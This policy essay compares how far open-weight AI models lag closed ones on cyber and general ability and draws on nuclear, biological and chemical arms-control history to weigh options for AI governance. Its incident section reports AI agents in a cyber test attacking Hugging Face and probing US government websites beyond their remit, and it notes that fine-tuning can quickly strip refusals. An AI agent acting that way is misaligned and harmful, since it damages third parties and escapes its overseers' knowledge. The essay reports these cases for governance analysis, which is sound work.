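The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block some requests and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, as AISI points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model's built-in refusals remain, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can remove them within minutes. It is therefore reasonable to treat a closed model's capabilities as widely available from the date an equally capable open-weight model is released.

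Researchers usually measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding a closed model it matches and counting the months between their release dates. AISI used 70 short tasks, the hardest of which normally require ten years' experience, as well as simulated attacks on computer networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published its own comparisons, including *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from a Chinese company. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability and has a separate index for cybersecurity.

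| Tester | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Average for the leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 (measured in October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

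The estimates range from four to eight months, with no clear trend. AISI measured a cyber lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, and the lag on its tests has since narrowed. Epoch AI estimated a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and a slightly longer one in 2026.

Developers' own results make the lag look much shorter than outside evaluations do, and officials who relied on them would think they had almost no time. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, but CAISI, which included tests that are not public, found a lag of eight months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's results put GLM-5.3 ahead of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one hacking benchmark, but Epoch AI later placed it six or seven months behind.

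Counting from release dates, as the table does, may instead understate how long an ability exists before it spreads. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies probably have much better models in-house and take months to release them, while Chinese companies spend those months catching up. Governments can use this extra time only if the companies tell them what the unreleased models can do.

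Open-weight models can also gain an ability before they can use it reliably. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

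OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyber capability, on 5 February 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released 131 days later on 16 June, performed about as well on AISI's short tasks, but not in the longer simulations. On 22 June, leaders from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). They were also concerned about stronger future models, but anyone could already download a model close to GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

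### The falling price of a fixed capability

Price could also delay the spread of an ability, but only for as long as attackers can't afford it. Suppose that a task costs $100,000 when a model first becomes able to do it and that an attacker has $100. The price has to fall 1,000-fold. In general, if the cost is C, the budget is B and the price falls by a factor f each year, the wait in years is

t = log(C/B) / log(f)

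The value of f is in dispute. Gomes cites Stanford's estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. He also cites Epoch AI's finding that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with about 40-fold typical. The attacker in the example would wait just over three years at 9-fold, just under two at 40-fold, and about one at 900-fold.

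Most such figures are prices per token, but an attacker pays for a finished task, and some models use many more tokens to finish one. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, DeepSeek's output tokens were about a quarter cheaper, but its cost for completed tasks ranged from 53% less to 41% more. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, while Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, cost $15.17, or 2.5 times as much. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, cost $12.50, or about 45 times as much. These ratios differ too much for any single rate of decline to be a safe basis for policy.

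Price may not matter much for hacking. One run of AISI's simulated attack cost roughly $85 even with the closed models, so safeguards and monitoring were a bigger obstacle to a criminal than price. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update containing the fix. Price may matter more for abilities that require very long runs, or for people who want to use their own computers to avoid attention. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware were a year or less behind the best models.

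### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She is replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep AI that terrorists could misuse from spreading. Toner agrees that such AI could be catastrophic, but thinks that trying to prevent its spread indefinitely would fail and would require increasingly intrusive measures.

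Toner's argument depends on the difference between the best model at any moment and a fixed level of ability. The best model keeps getting more expensive to train, so only a few companies can make one and governments can watch them. But training a model with a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

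Toner would use the buffer to strengthen defences instead. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. Toner adds a deadline and suggests two ways to give defenders more time. Governments and companies can delay open release, and better forecasts can let defenders start sooner. She therefore supports limited restrictions if people use the time they gain.

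Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it gave only selected security partners access to the model while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By mid-October Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for cybersecurity, so the delay probably lasted no more than about two months.

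Toner admits that the buffer might be too short if AI advances very quickly, and that a new technique could eliminate it by suddenly making models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Defenders may also be slow to use whatever time they get. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend against an attack in July 2026, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks such systems can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Firefox result supports him, since users did not yet have the fixes that existed.

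### Why the lag may be different in biology

Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. If it started no later than OpenAI's High rating in July 2025, and open-weight models lag as far behind in biology as in general ability, it ended between November 2025 and March 2026. But nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement of the lag in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

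The lag could be longer. Developers compete on coding and mathematics, so they have good reason to catch up there first. They can also leave dangerous biology papers out of a model's training data, whereas hacking requires many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Making a virus also takes a laboratory, materials and skill, so dangerous advice may spread well before many people can act on it.

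Other differences make biology more worrying. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. If they were, an open-weight model could sharply widen access to sensitive biological information on the day of its release because it refuses less often, even if it contained no more knowledge than closed models.

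Biological danger also takes longer to confirm. A computer can check within hours whether an attack program works, but the Active Site results came out six months after the last laboratory session. Open-weight models lag by three or four months, so they had probably matched the trial's models in general ability before anyone outside saw the results. Decision-makers could therefore get their best evidence of a biological danger after the model that poses it can no longer be withdrawn.

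### How late outsiders learn of a danger

After testing Astra, OpenAI concluded one evening that it could not rule out Critical abilities. It disclosed the test results to the public the next day and began to release the model about four weeks later.

Actual incidents took longer to become public. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Detailed public accounts followed on 26 August, six weeks after the attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave the incident as one of its reasons for strengthening safeguards during training.

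For a regulator, the week in July matters more than the six weeks before the full reports, because the company with the best access to the evidence did not know what its own system had done. A legal duty to report immediately could not have produced an earlier answer. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, so the models that attacked Hugging Face were ones it had not rated Critical. A regulator with powers only over models rated Critical could not have acted on this attack.

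Government systems have been targets too. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer. The public dates don't make clear when each agency found out, so the incident is weaker evidence of how long the delay was.

### An estimate of the warning interval

Open-weight equivalents of closed models appear four to eight months after the closed model's release, according to independent measurements. When decision-makers find out has varied more. They found out roughly a month before release in Astra's case, but Anthropic's announcement about its acceleration threshold may have come nearly four months late. Combining the extremes gives decision-makers between zero and nine months of warning before an open-weight equivalent appears (4 − 4 and 8 + 1). If developers report promptly, four to eight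 months is a better guess.

That lag is shorter than the one-year interval in the earlier tenfold example, and far shorter than the three or four years that example allowed for building a regulator. It is also too short for a government that has only passed a law or only recruited the staff, since either would leave 18 months of work. Of the approaches considered earlier, only standby powers with trained staff would be ready in time. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model as good at hacking as the first Astra would appear between January and May 2027.

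The estimate is based on a handful of models, most of them Chinese, and on benchmarks that may not reflect what attackers can do. AISI cautions that open-weight developers may not be able to repeat the large jumps of April 2026, which would make the interval longer. The interval would also grow if leading Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, and it could disappear if someone stole a closed model's weights. The estimate also doesn't measure how long a weapon invented with AI's help would take to spread. No such weapon is publicly known. Depending on the materials and factories it required, governments could have years before it spread or, as in the "easy nukes" story, almost no time.

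## Nuclear, biological and chemical controls built after the weapons existed

Governments built the main international controls on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons after at least one state had them. By then they knew what the weapons were and roughly what they could do, which is the supposed advantage of waiting. Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb worked, and negotiators had some time, because the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until August 1949, four years after the Americans used theirs. Yet the most ambitious plan for controlling nuclear technology had failed by the end of 1946.

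### International ownership of dangerous plants

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to study how to control the new technology. To prepare an American position, the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which asked a panel of consultants for a plan. The best-known consultant was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. The panel finished its plan in March. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the Acheson–Lilienthal report the most detailed American proposal of the period.

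The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, do all the mining, and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. States and companies could do safer work, such as running research reactors and eventually power stations, under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority. The report rejected the simpler plan of having every country promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check. It argued that inspection alone could not enforce such a promise while rival states ran the dangerous plants.

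International ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. Any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to work out what its owners intended. The consultants also argued that a secret bomb programme would need so many large and unusual operations that no state could hide them all. If a programme has n stages and inspectors have a probability p of noticing each one, the chance that they notice at least one is

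1 − (1 − p)^n

If each stage of a five-stage programme had an illustrative 30% chance of detection, the chance of discovering the programme would be 83%. This calculation treats the stages as independent, so it overstates the chance if a state that hides one stage well also hides the others well.

The consultants doubted that good scientists would want to work for a police force, but thought they might join an organisation doing advanced research. Its engineers would visit power stations to give technical advice, and would learn more there than an ordinary inspector. The Authority would also study atomic explosives itself. If a new material could be used in bombs, it would be the first to know and could extend the controls. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the government for access.

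The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if the plan collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, none would gain a decisive advantage.

But the plan also contained a serious technical mistake. The consultants believed the Authority could "denature" uranium and plutonium so that the material would work in a reactor but not in a bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe point out is impossible. A treaty based on the report might have supplied bomb material to licensed reactors around the world. Some of the people who understood the technology best made this mistake months after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, so waiting until a weapon exists does not guarantee that regulators will understand it.

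### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report would have relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement rather than immediate punishment. Baruch made the proposal considerably tougher by calling for swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, that no member of the Security Council could veto. He presented his plan on 14 June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different one.

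| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority owns mines and dangerous plants | The Authority controls the most dangerous activities, and private companies mine and refine | No international ownership |
| Checks | Control of raw materials, licences and visits by technical staff | Licences and inspections, starting with a survey of raw materials | A committee under the Security Council |
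| Punishment | Left largely open | Swift and certain, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages once the Authority exists | Given up after controls and punishments are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

The last row was the hardest to settle. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from Australian foreign minister H. V. Evatt, quotes the American terms. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones only after "an adequate system for control" was in "effective operation". Meanwhile, the Soviet Union would have to let foreigners survey its uranium.

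Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared Baruch's plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium reserves. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have left after the early stages having learned a lot and given up little. The Soviet plan had the same fault in reverse, since it required the Americans to destroy their bombs almost at once.

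The public argument was mostly about the Security Council veto, which probably mattered less. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic". Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought it was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse and the other countries could go to war whether or not anyone had vetoed a resolution. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was crucial, which left him little room to compromise. In December the commission approved his plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended the matter, although the commission survived until 1952, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026).

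### Why the negotiations failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes. Only one side had atomic bombs, so it was very hard to find a sequence of steps that would have kept both safe throughout. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown where the Soviet facilities were, making them easier to bomb. This fear was reasonable, since several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, often a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war.

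Many American leaders did not want to give up the bomb because their army had shrunk after the war and could not have defended Europe against a Soviet invasion. They also thought they had plenty of time, although two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry, and one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Officials can evidently misjudge how much time they have even when they understand the danger well.

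A fairer American offer might still have failed. Most historians think Stalin would have rejected any form of international control, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* includes Soviet documents showing that Stalin followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of military power. They also warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

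The case partly supports the argument that rivals should agree before they know who will win. By 1946 the United States had won the race for the bomb, and it offered terms that protected its lead. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before it was ready. They didn't, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. But the Americans were already far ahead in 1944. An agreement made while the race was still even would have had to come several years earlier, when few politicians had heard of nuclear fission.

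### National law, inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Congress moved faster than the diplomats, passing the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime laboratories and factories. It also gave the government a monopoly on bomb material and strict control over technical information. This was much easier than regulating an established industry, because the government already owned almost everything the law covered.

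The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 settled who would control nuclear technology within the United States, but did nothing to stop an arms race. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Zaidi and Dafoe think the fight over the act hurt the international negotiations. Scientists who supported international control spent much of 1946 lobbying for civilian control at home. Republicans who sided with the military on the domestic law also tended to side with it against international control.

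The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was much weaker than the body Oppenheimer and his colleagues had wanted. It owns no mines. It promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that nobody uses it as cover for making weapons. In these checks, called nuclear safeguards, inspectors and accountants track nuclear material to detect any diversion to weapons. Inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a violation to the Security Council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force in response, so the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish still applies.

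The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, after five countries had tested nuclear weapons. It let those five keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate on disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire any and to accept safeguards, in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this worked when the Baruch Plan hadn't because the two superpowers could destroy each other by 1968, both would gain if nobody else acquired the bomb, and neither had to give up an advantage over the other.

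Later arms treaties between the superpowers support this explanation. Under START I, which took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors could permanently monitor certain sites in each other's country and check any vehicle large enough to carry a missile covered by the treaty. Stalin would hardly have allowed that in 1946. But inspections depended on political relations, and Russia stopped allowing them under the successor treaty in 2022, after invading Ukraine.

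### What the inspectors missed

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let IAEA inspectors visit the sites it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium on a large scale. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research complex the agency had been inspecting for years. Inspectors cannot notice the stages of a secret programme that take place in buildings they never enter.

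The agency responded slowly. In 1992 its board confirmed that inspectors could ask to see undeclared sites. In 1997, six years after the discovery, it approved the Additional Protocol, under which countries give the agency more information and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors can also take samples of dust and soil, which may contain traces of secret nuclear work. The protocol is voluntary, so a government can stay in the treaty without accepting it.

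Inspectors also missed Iran's secret nuclear work, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive monitoring. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had found that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped complying, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. After 2002 the inspectors gave governments good information but could not make them use it well.

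### How much credit the nuclear institutions deserve

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. Bomb material is very hard to make, and this alone would have kept many countries from building weapons, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA can explain only part of the low number.

Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons, but probably chose not to largely because the United States had promised to defend them and they feared losing that protection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped by letting such countries show their neighbours that they had not started a weapons programme. South Africa is perhaps the best example. It had built six bombs, but dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and let the IAEA check its account of the programme. The decision to disarm was political, but without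 inspectors other countries would have had much less reason to believe that South Africa had done so.

Most failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons were beyond the reach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the treaty deserves little credit for this because it left the largest arsenals in place. Deterrence probably prevented some wars, and the many close calls suggest that luck did too.

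Safeguards probably make it harder for terrorists to obtain material from civilian plants, but the main obstacle has been the physical difficulty of making a bomb. Nuclear weapons spread slowly, so governments had decades to set up the IAEA, agree the Non-Proliferation Treaty and correct the weaknesses in safeguards that Iraq exposed. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, where nuclear weapons are easy to make, the same institutions would have arrived far too late.

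### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues explain that members share information voluntarily, raise suspicions through consultation and hold conferences to discuss new science. Even a well-funded inspectorate would struggle, because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. Checking for missing material, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium, would reveal little because a laboratory can grow more bacteria from a single cell.

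The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention provided no way to find out the truth, and it took defectors to expose the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

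The Biological Weapons Convention may have made matters worse in one respect, since other governments could have mistaken a signature for evidence of disarmament. The United States, however, was not tricked into disarming. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because the country's nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected their proposal in 2001. One of its concerns, according to Wasil and colleagues, was that inspectors might expose companies' confidential information.

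Most countries seem to have obeyed the Biological Weapons Convention, but it is hard to tell how much difference it made. Many generals would not have wanted biological weapons anyway, because they work slowly and a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it. These drawbacks would not discourage a cult that wanted to kill everyone. The convention's requirement that each member prevent people on its territory from making biological weapons is more relevant to the danger from small groups, but no inspectors check whether members have done this properly.

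### A chemical ban with inspectors

After the gas attacks of the First World War, countries agreed in 1925 not to use chemical weapons, but they could still make and store them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and now has 193 members, also banned possession. It took effect in 1997 and set up an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW watches members destroy their weapons, inspects private chemical plants and investigates reported attacks. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another country, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

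Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and they had destroyed all of it by July 2023, when the United States finished. This is the convention's greatest achievement, even though it came 11 years after the final deadline. The United States and Russia would probably have destroyed much of their stockpiles anyway, because the Cold War had ended and gas is of limited use against well-equipped troops. They had agreed to large cuts in 1990, before the convention existed. The inspectors' main contribution was to let every member see that the others were destroying their weapons.

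Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could be sure only about the weapons that members had declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But its government used chemical weapons again, and the other members suspended some of its rights in 2021. In 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, less than a year after Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile. The OPCW identified the poison, and Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

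The contrast between chemical and biological weapons is imperfect evidence that inspection works. Thousands of tonnes of nerve gas are easy to count, and countries may have accepted chemical inspections partly because such inspections could work. The contrast therefore doesn't show that an inspectorate modelled on the OPCW could have stopped the Soviet biological programme. It might have made the programme harder and more expensive to hide, and that alone could have been worthwhile.

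### Scarce materials and copyable software

Hatz reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about governing AI, and the IAEA is one of their most common models. Critics think the comparison is misleading. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that atomic bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide, and that AI weapons probably won't be either. Nuclear technology also needs specific materials found in only some parts of the world, while anyone with enough storage can copy an AI model.

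Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends the comparison with nuclear technology on the grounds that, although a finished model is software, training one of the best models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, a large data centre and a great deal of electricity. Belfield says training runs could be 10,000 times larger in 2030 than the one that produced GPT-4. One run would then need five gigawatts, the power demand of a city of a million people, and tens of millions of today's advanced chips. An international agency could watch the data centres, and governments could refuse to export chips to countries that didn't follow its rules.

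The supply chain for AI chips is in some ways easier to control than the nuclear one. Belfield reports that each item on the main international list of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, also thinks monitoring could be manageable if it concentrated on chips and if people developed the technical methods and institutions in advance.

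This reply is good on building the best models, but weaker on models that already exist. A thief who steals a kilogram of plutonium has only that kilogram, and its owner will find it missing, whereas somebody who copies a model can make a thousand more copies while the owner still has the original. Copying is also harder to detect. A secret training programme might have five stages, and if inspectors had a 30% chance of noticing each one, their chance of catching the offender would be 83% under the detection formula. Copying a model has only one stage, so their chance would be 30%, and by then the copies might be everywhere. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips, accept that publishing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

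As Toner argued, training a model with a given dangerous ability gets cheaper every year. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years.

Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if software improved dramatically or companies could spread training over many small sites. Cotra estimates that software at Anthropic has been improving two to three times as fast as before, which suggests that part of this is already happening. But the company's training runs have also kept growing, so large data centres still matter, and controls on chips could still delay the spread of the newest abilities.

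Weapons that AI helps to invent need their own controls, because their materials may be unrelated to chips. The IAEA would be a good model for a weapon that required something as scarce as enriched uranium. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for an engineered pathogen, but it has the weakest record of the nuclear, biological and chemical regimes.

### Few states and many companies

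Governments paid for nearly all nuclear research in the 1940s, but private companies now lead AI, and critics often argue that nuclear methods would therefore not work. Belfield replies that a regulator of the most advanced AI would have to oversee only five to ten very large companies. The OPCW's inspections of private chemical plants also suggest that private ownership alone does not make regulation unworkable. Trade secrets might be a greater obstacle, as they were for the biological convention.

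A more convincing difference is that governments will lose more by restricting AI chips than they would have lost by handing over a few uranium mines in 1946. No business depended on nuclear power when Baruch spoke that year, but AI is already important in many industries, and the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a harmless one.

Zaidi and Dafoe add a strategic difference between nuclear weapons and AI that could matter more than the other two. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, it gains little from more bombs. They see no obvious point at which more powerful AI would stop being worth having. If there isn't one, the two leading powers may never reach the sort of balance that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty acceptable to both superpowers. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an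 understanding of what a stable balance would look like.

### Agreed danger and disputed danger

Another common criticism of the IAEA model is that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons but don't agree about AI. Belfield answers that the leading states already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing models will help settle how serious the threat is. Tests have since produced strong evidence about hacking but much less conclusive evidence about biological weapons.

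This criticism assumes that countries that agree about a danger will also agree about controls, but history gives that only limited support. American and Soviet leaders knew in 1946 what an atomic bomb could do, yet neither would accept the other's terms for controlling it. In 1972 they agreed to ban biological weapons without a disaster comparable to Hiroshima, and the United States had already decided it didn't need such weapons. What the most powerful countries expected to lose by accepting controls seems to have mattered at least as much as how frightened they were.

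Fear made some difference. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States officially proposed putting its most powerful weapon under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe find this remarkable and attribute it to shock at the bomb, a terrible war and the prestige of the scientists. Such a plan would have seemed absurd before 1945. But by mid-1946 Truman's administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. An AI disaster might create a similar opportunity, which could close before anyone had worked out a detailed plan.

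*Silicon Sovereigns* saw no political appetite in 2025 for anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI. United Nations members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024 without mentioning such an agency. Belfield does not expect one to appear at once. He notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that it gained wider powers over decades. A weak agency that can grow is better than a perfect one that nobody will join. Belfield also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed, since 178 countries now belong to it and most assessments find it has been good at detecting violations, though Iraq and Iran are important exceptions.

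But gradual growth is a poor fit for a rapid transition. Ho and colleagues warn that an AI agency would find it hard to set standards that kept up with the technology, and harder still to monitor rival powers. The IAEA took six years to approve stronger inspections after it learned what it had missed in Iraq. If the estimates Ho and colleagues cite continued to hold, the computing cost of training a given AI model would fall a thousandfold over six years.

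## Rules adopted before or soon after a technology appeared

The IAEA had to regulate a technology that powerful governments already owned and valued. People who favour early regulation hope to avoid this by setting rules while a technology is still an idea or a laboratory result. Scientists and governments have tried this several times, and most of the rules held, although that is less encouraging if nobody wanted to break them.

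### Gene splicing and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague warned him in 1971 that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In 1973 scientists at a research conference warned in a public letter that other kinds of spliced DNA might also be dangerous. In July 1974, Berg and ten others asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would splice in DNA from animal viruses.

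As far as anyone knows, researchers in open laboratories observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the general pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. They still thought nobody should do the most dangerous experiments. ORF Middle East credits the meeting with influencing the rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in June 1976 and the biosafety levels used in laboratories worldwide.

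Nobody at Asilomar knew whether the danger was real. Later experiments suggested that most of it was not, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. The absence of a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the rules prevented one. The case is more useful for assessing Dean Ball's worry that early rules are hard to undo. The NIH could relax these rules easily because they were conditions on research grants, which officials could rewrite without going back to Congress.

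Scientists and companies badly wanted to use recombinant DNA. Genentech, founded in 1976, had bacteria making human insulin two years later. But researchers gave up very little, since the pause covered only some experiments and most of those could soon go ahead with precautions. The rules also applied only to people who took NIH money. Congress considered bills to cover everyone and passed none, but companies generally followed the rules voluntarily.

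The secret Soviet weapons programme did not follow the Asilomar rules on gene splicing. According to scientists who later defected, it used the technique to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which Berg's letter had asked researchers not to do. The Asilomar organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda. The rules worked for researchers who wanted to avoid accidents, published their results and depended on public grants.

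### Britain's embryo regulator

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. Four years later, the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. In its 1984 report, the committee proposed a licensing body and a ban on keeping human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, roughly when the first sign of a nervous system appears.

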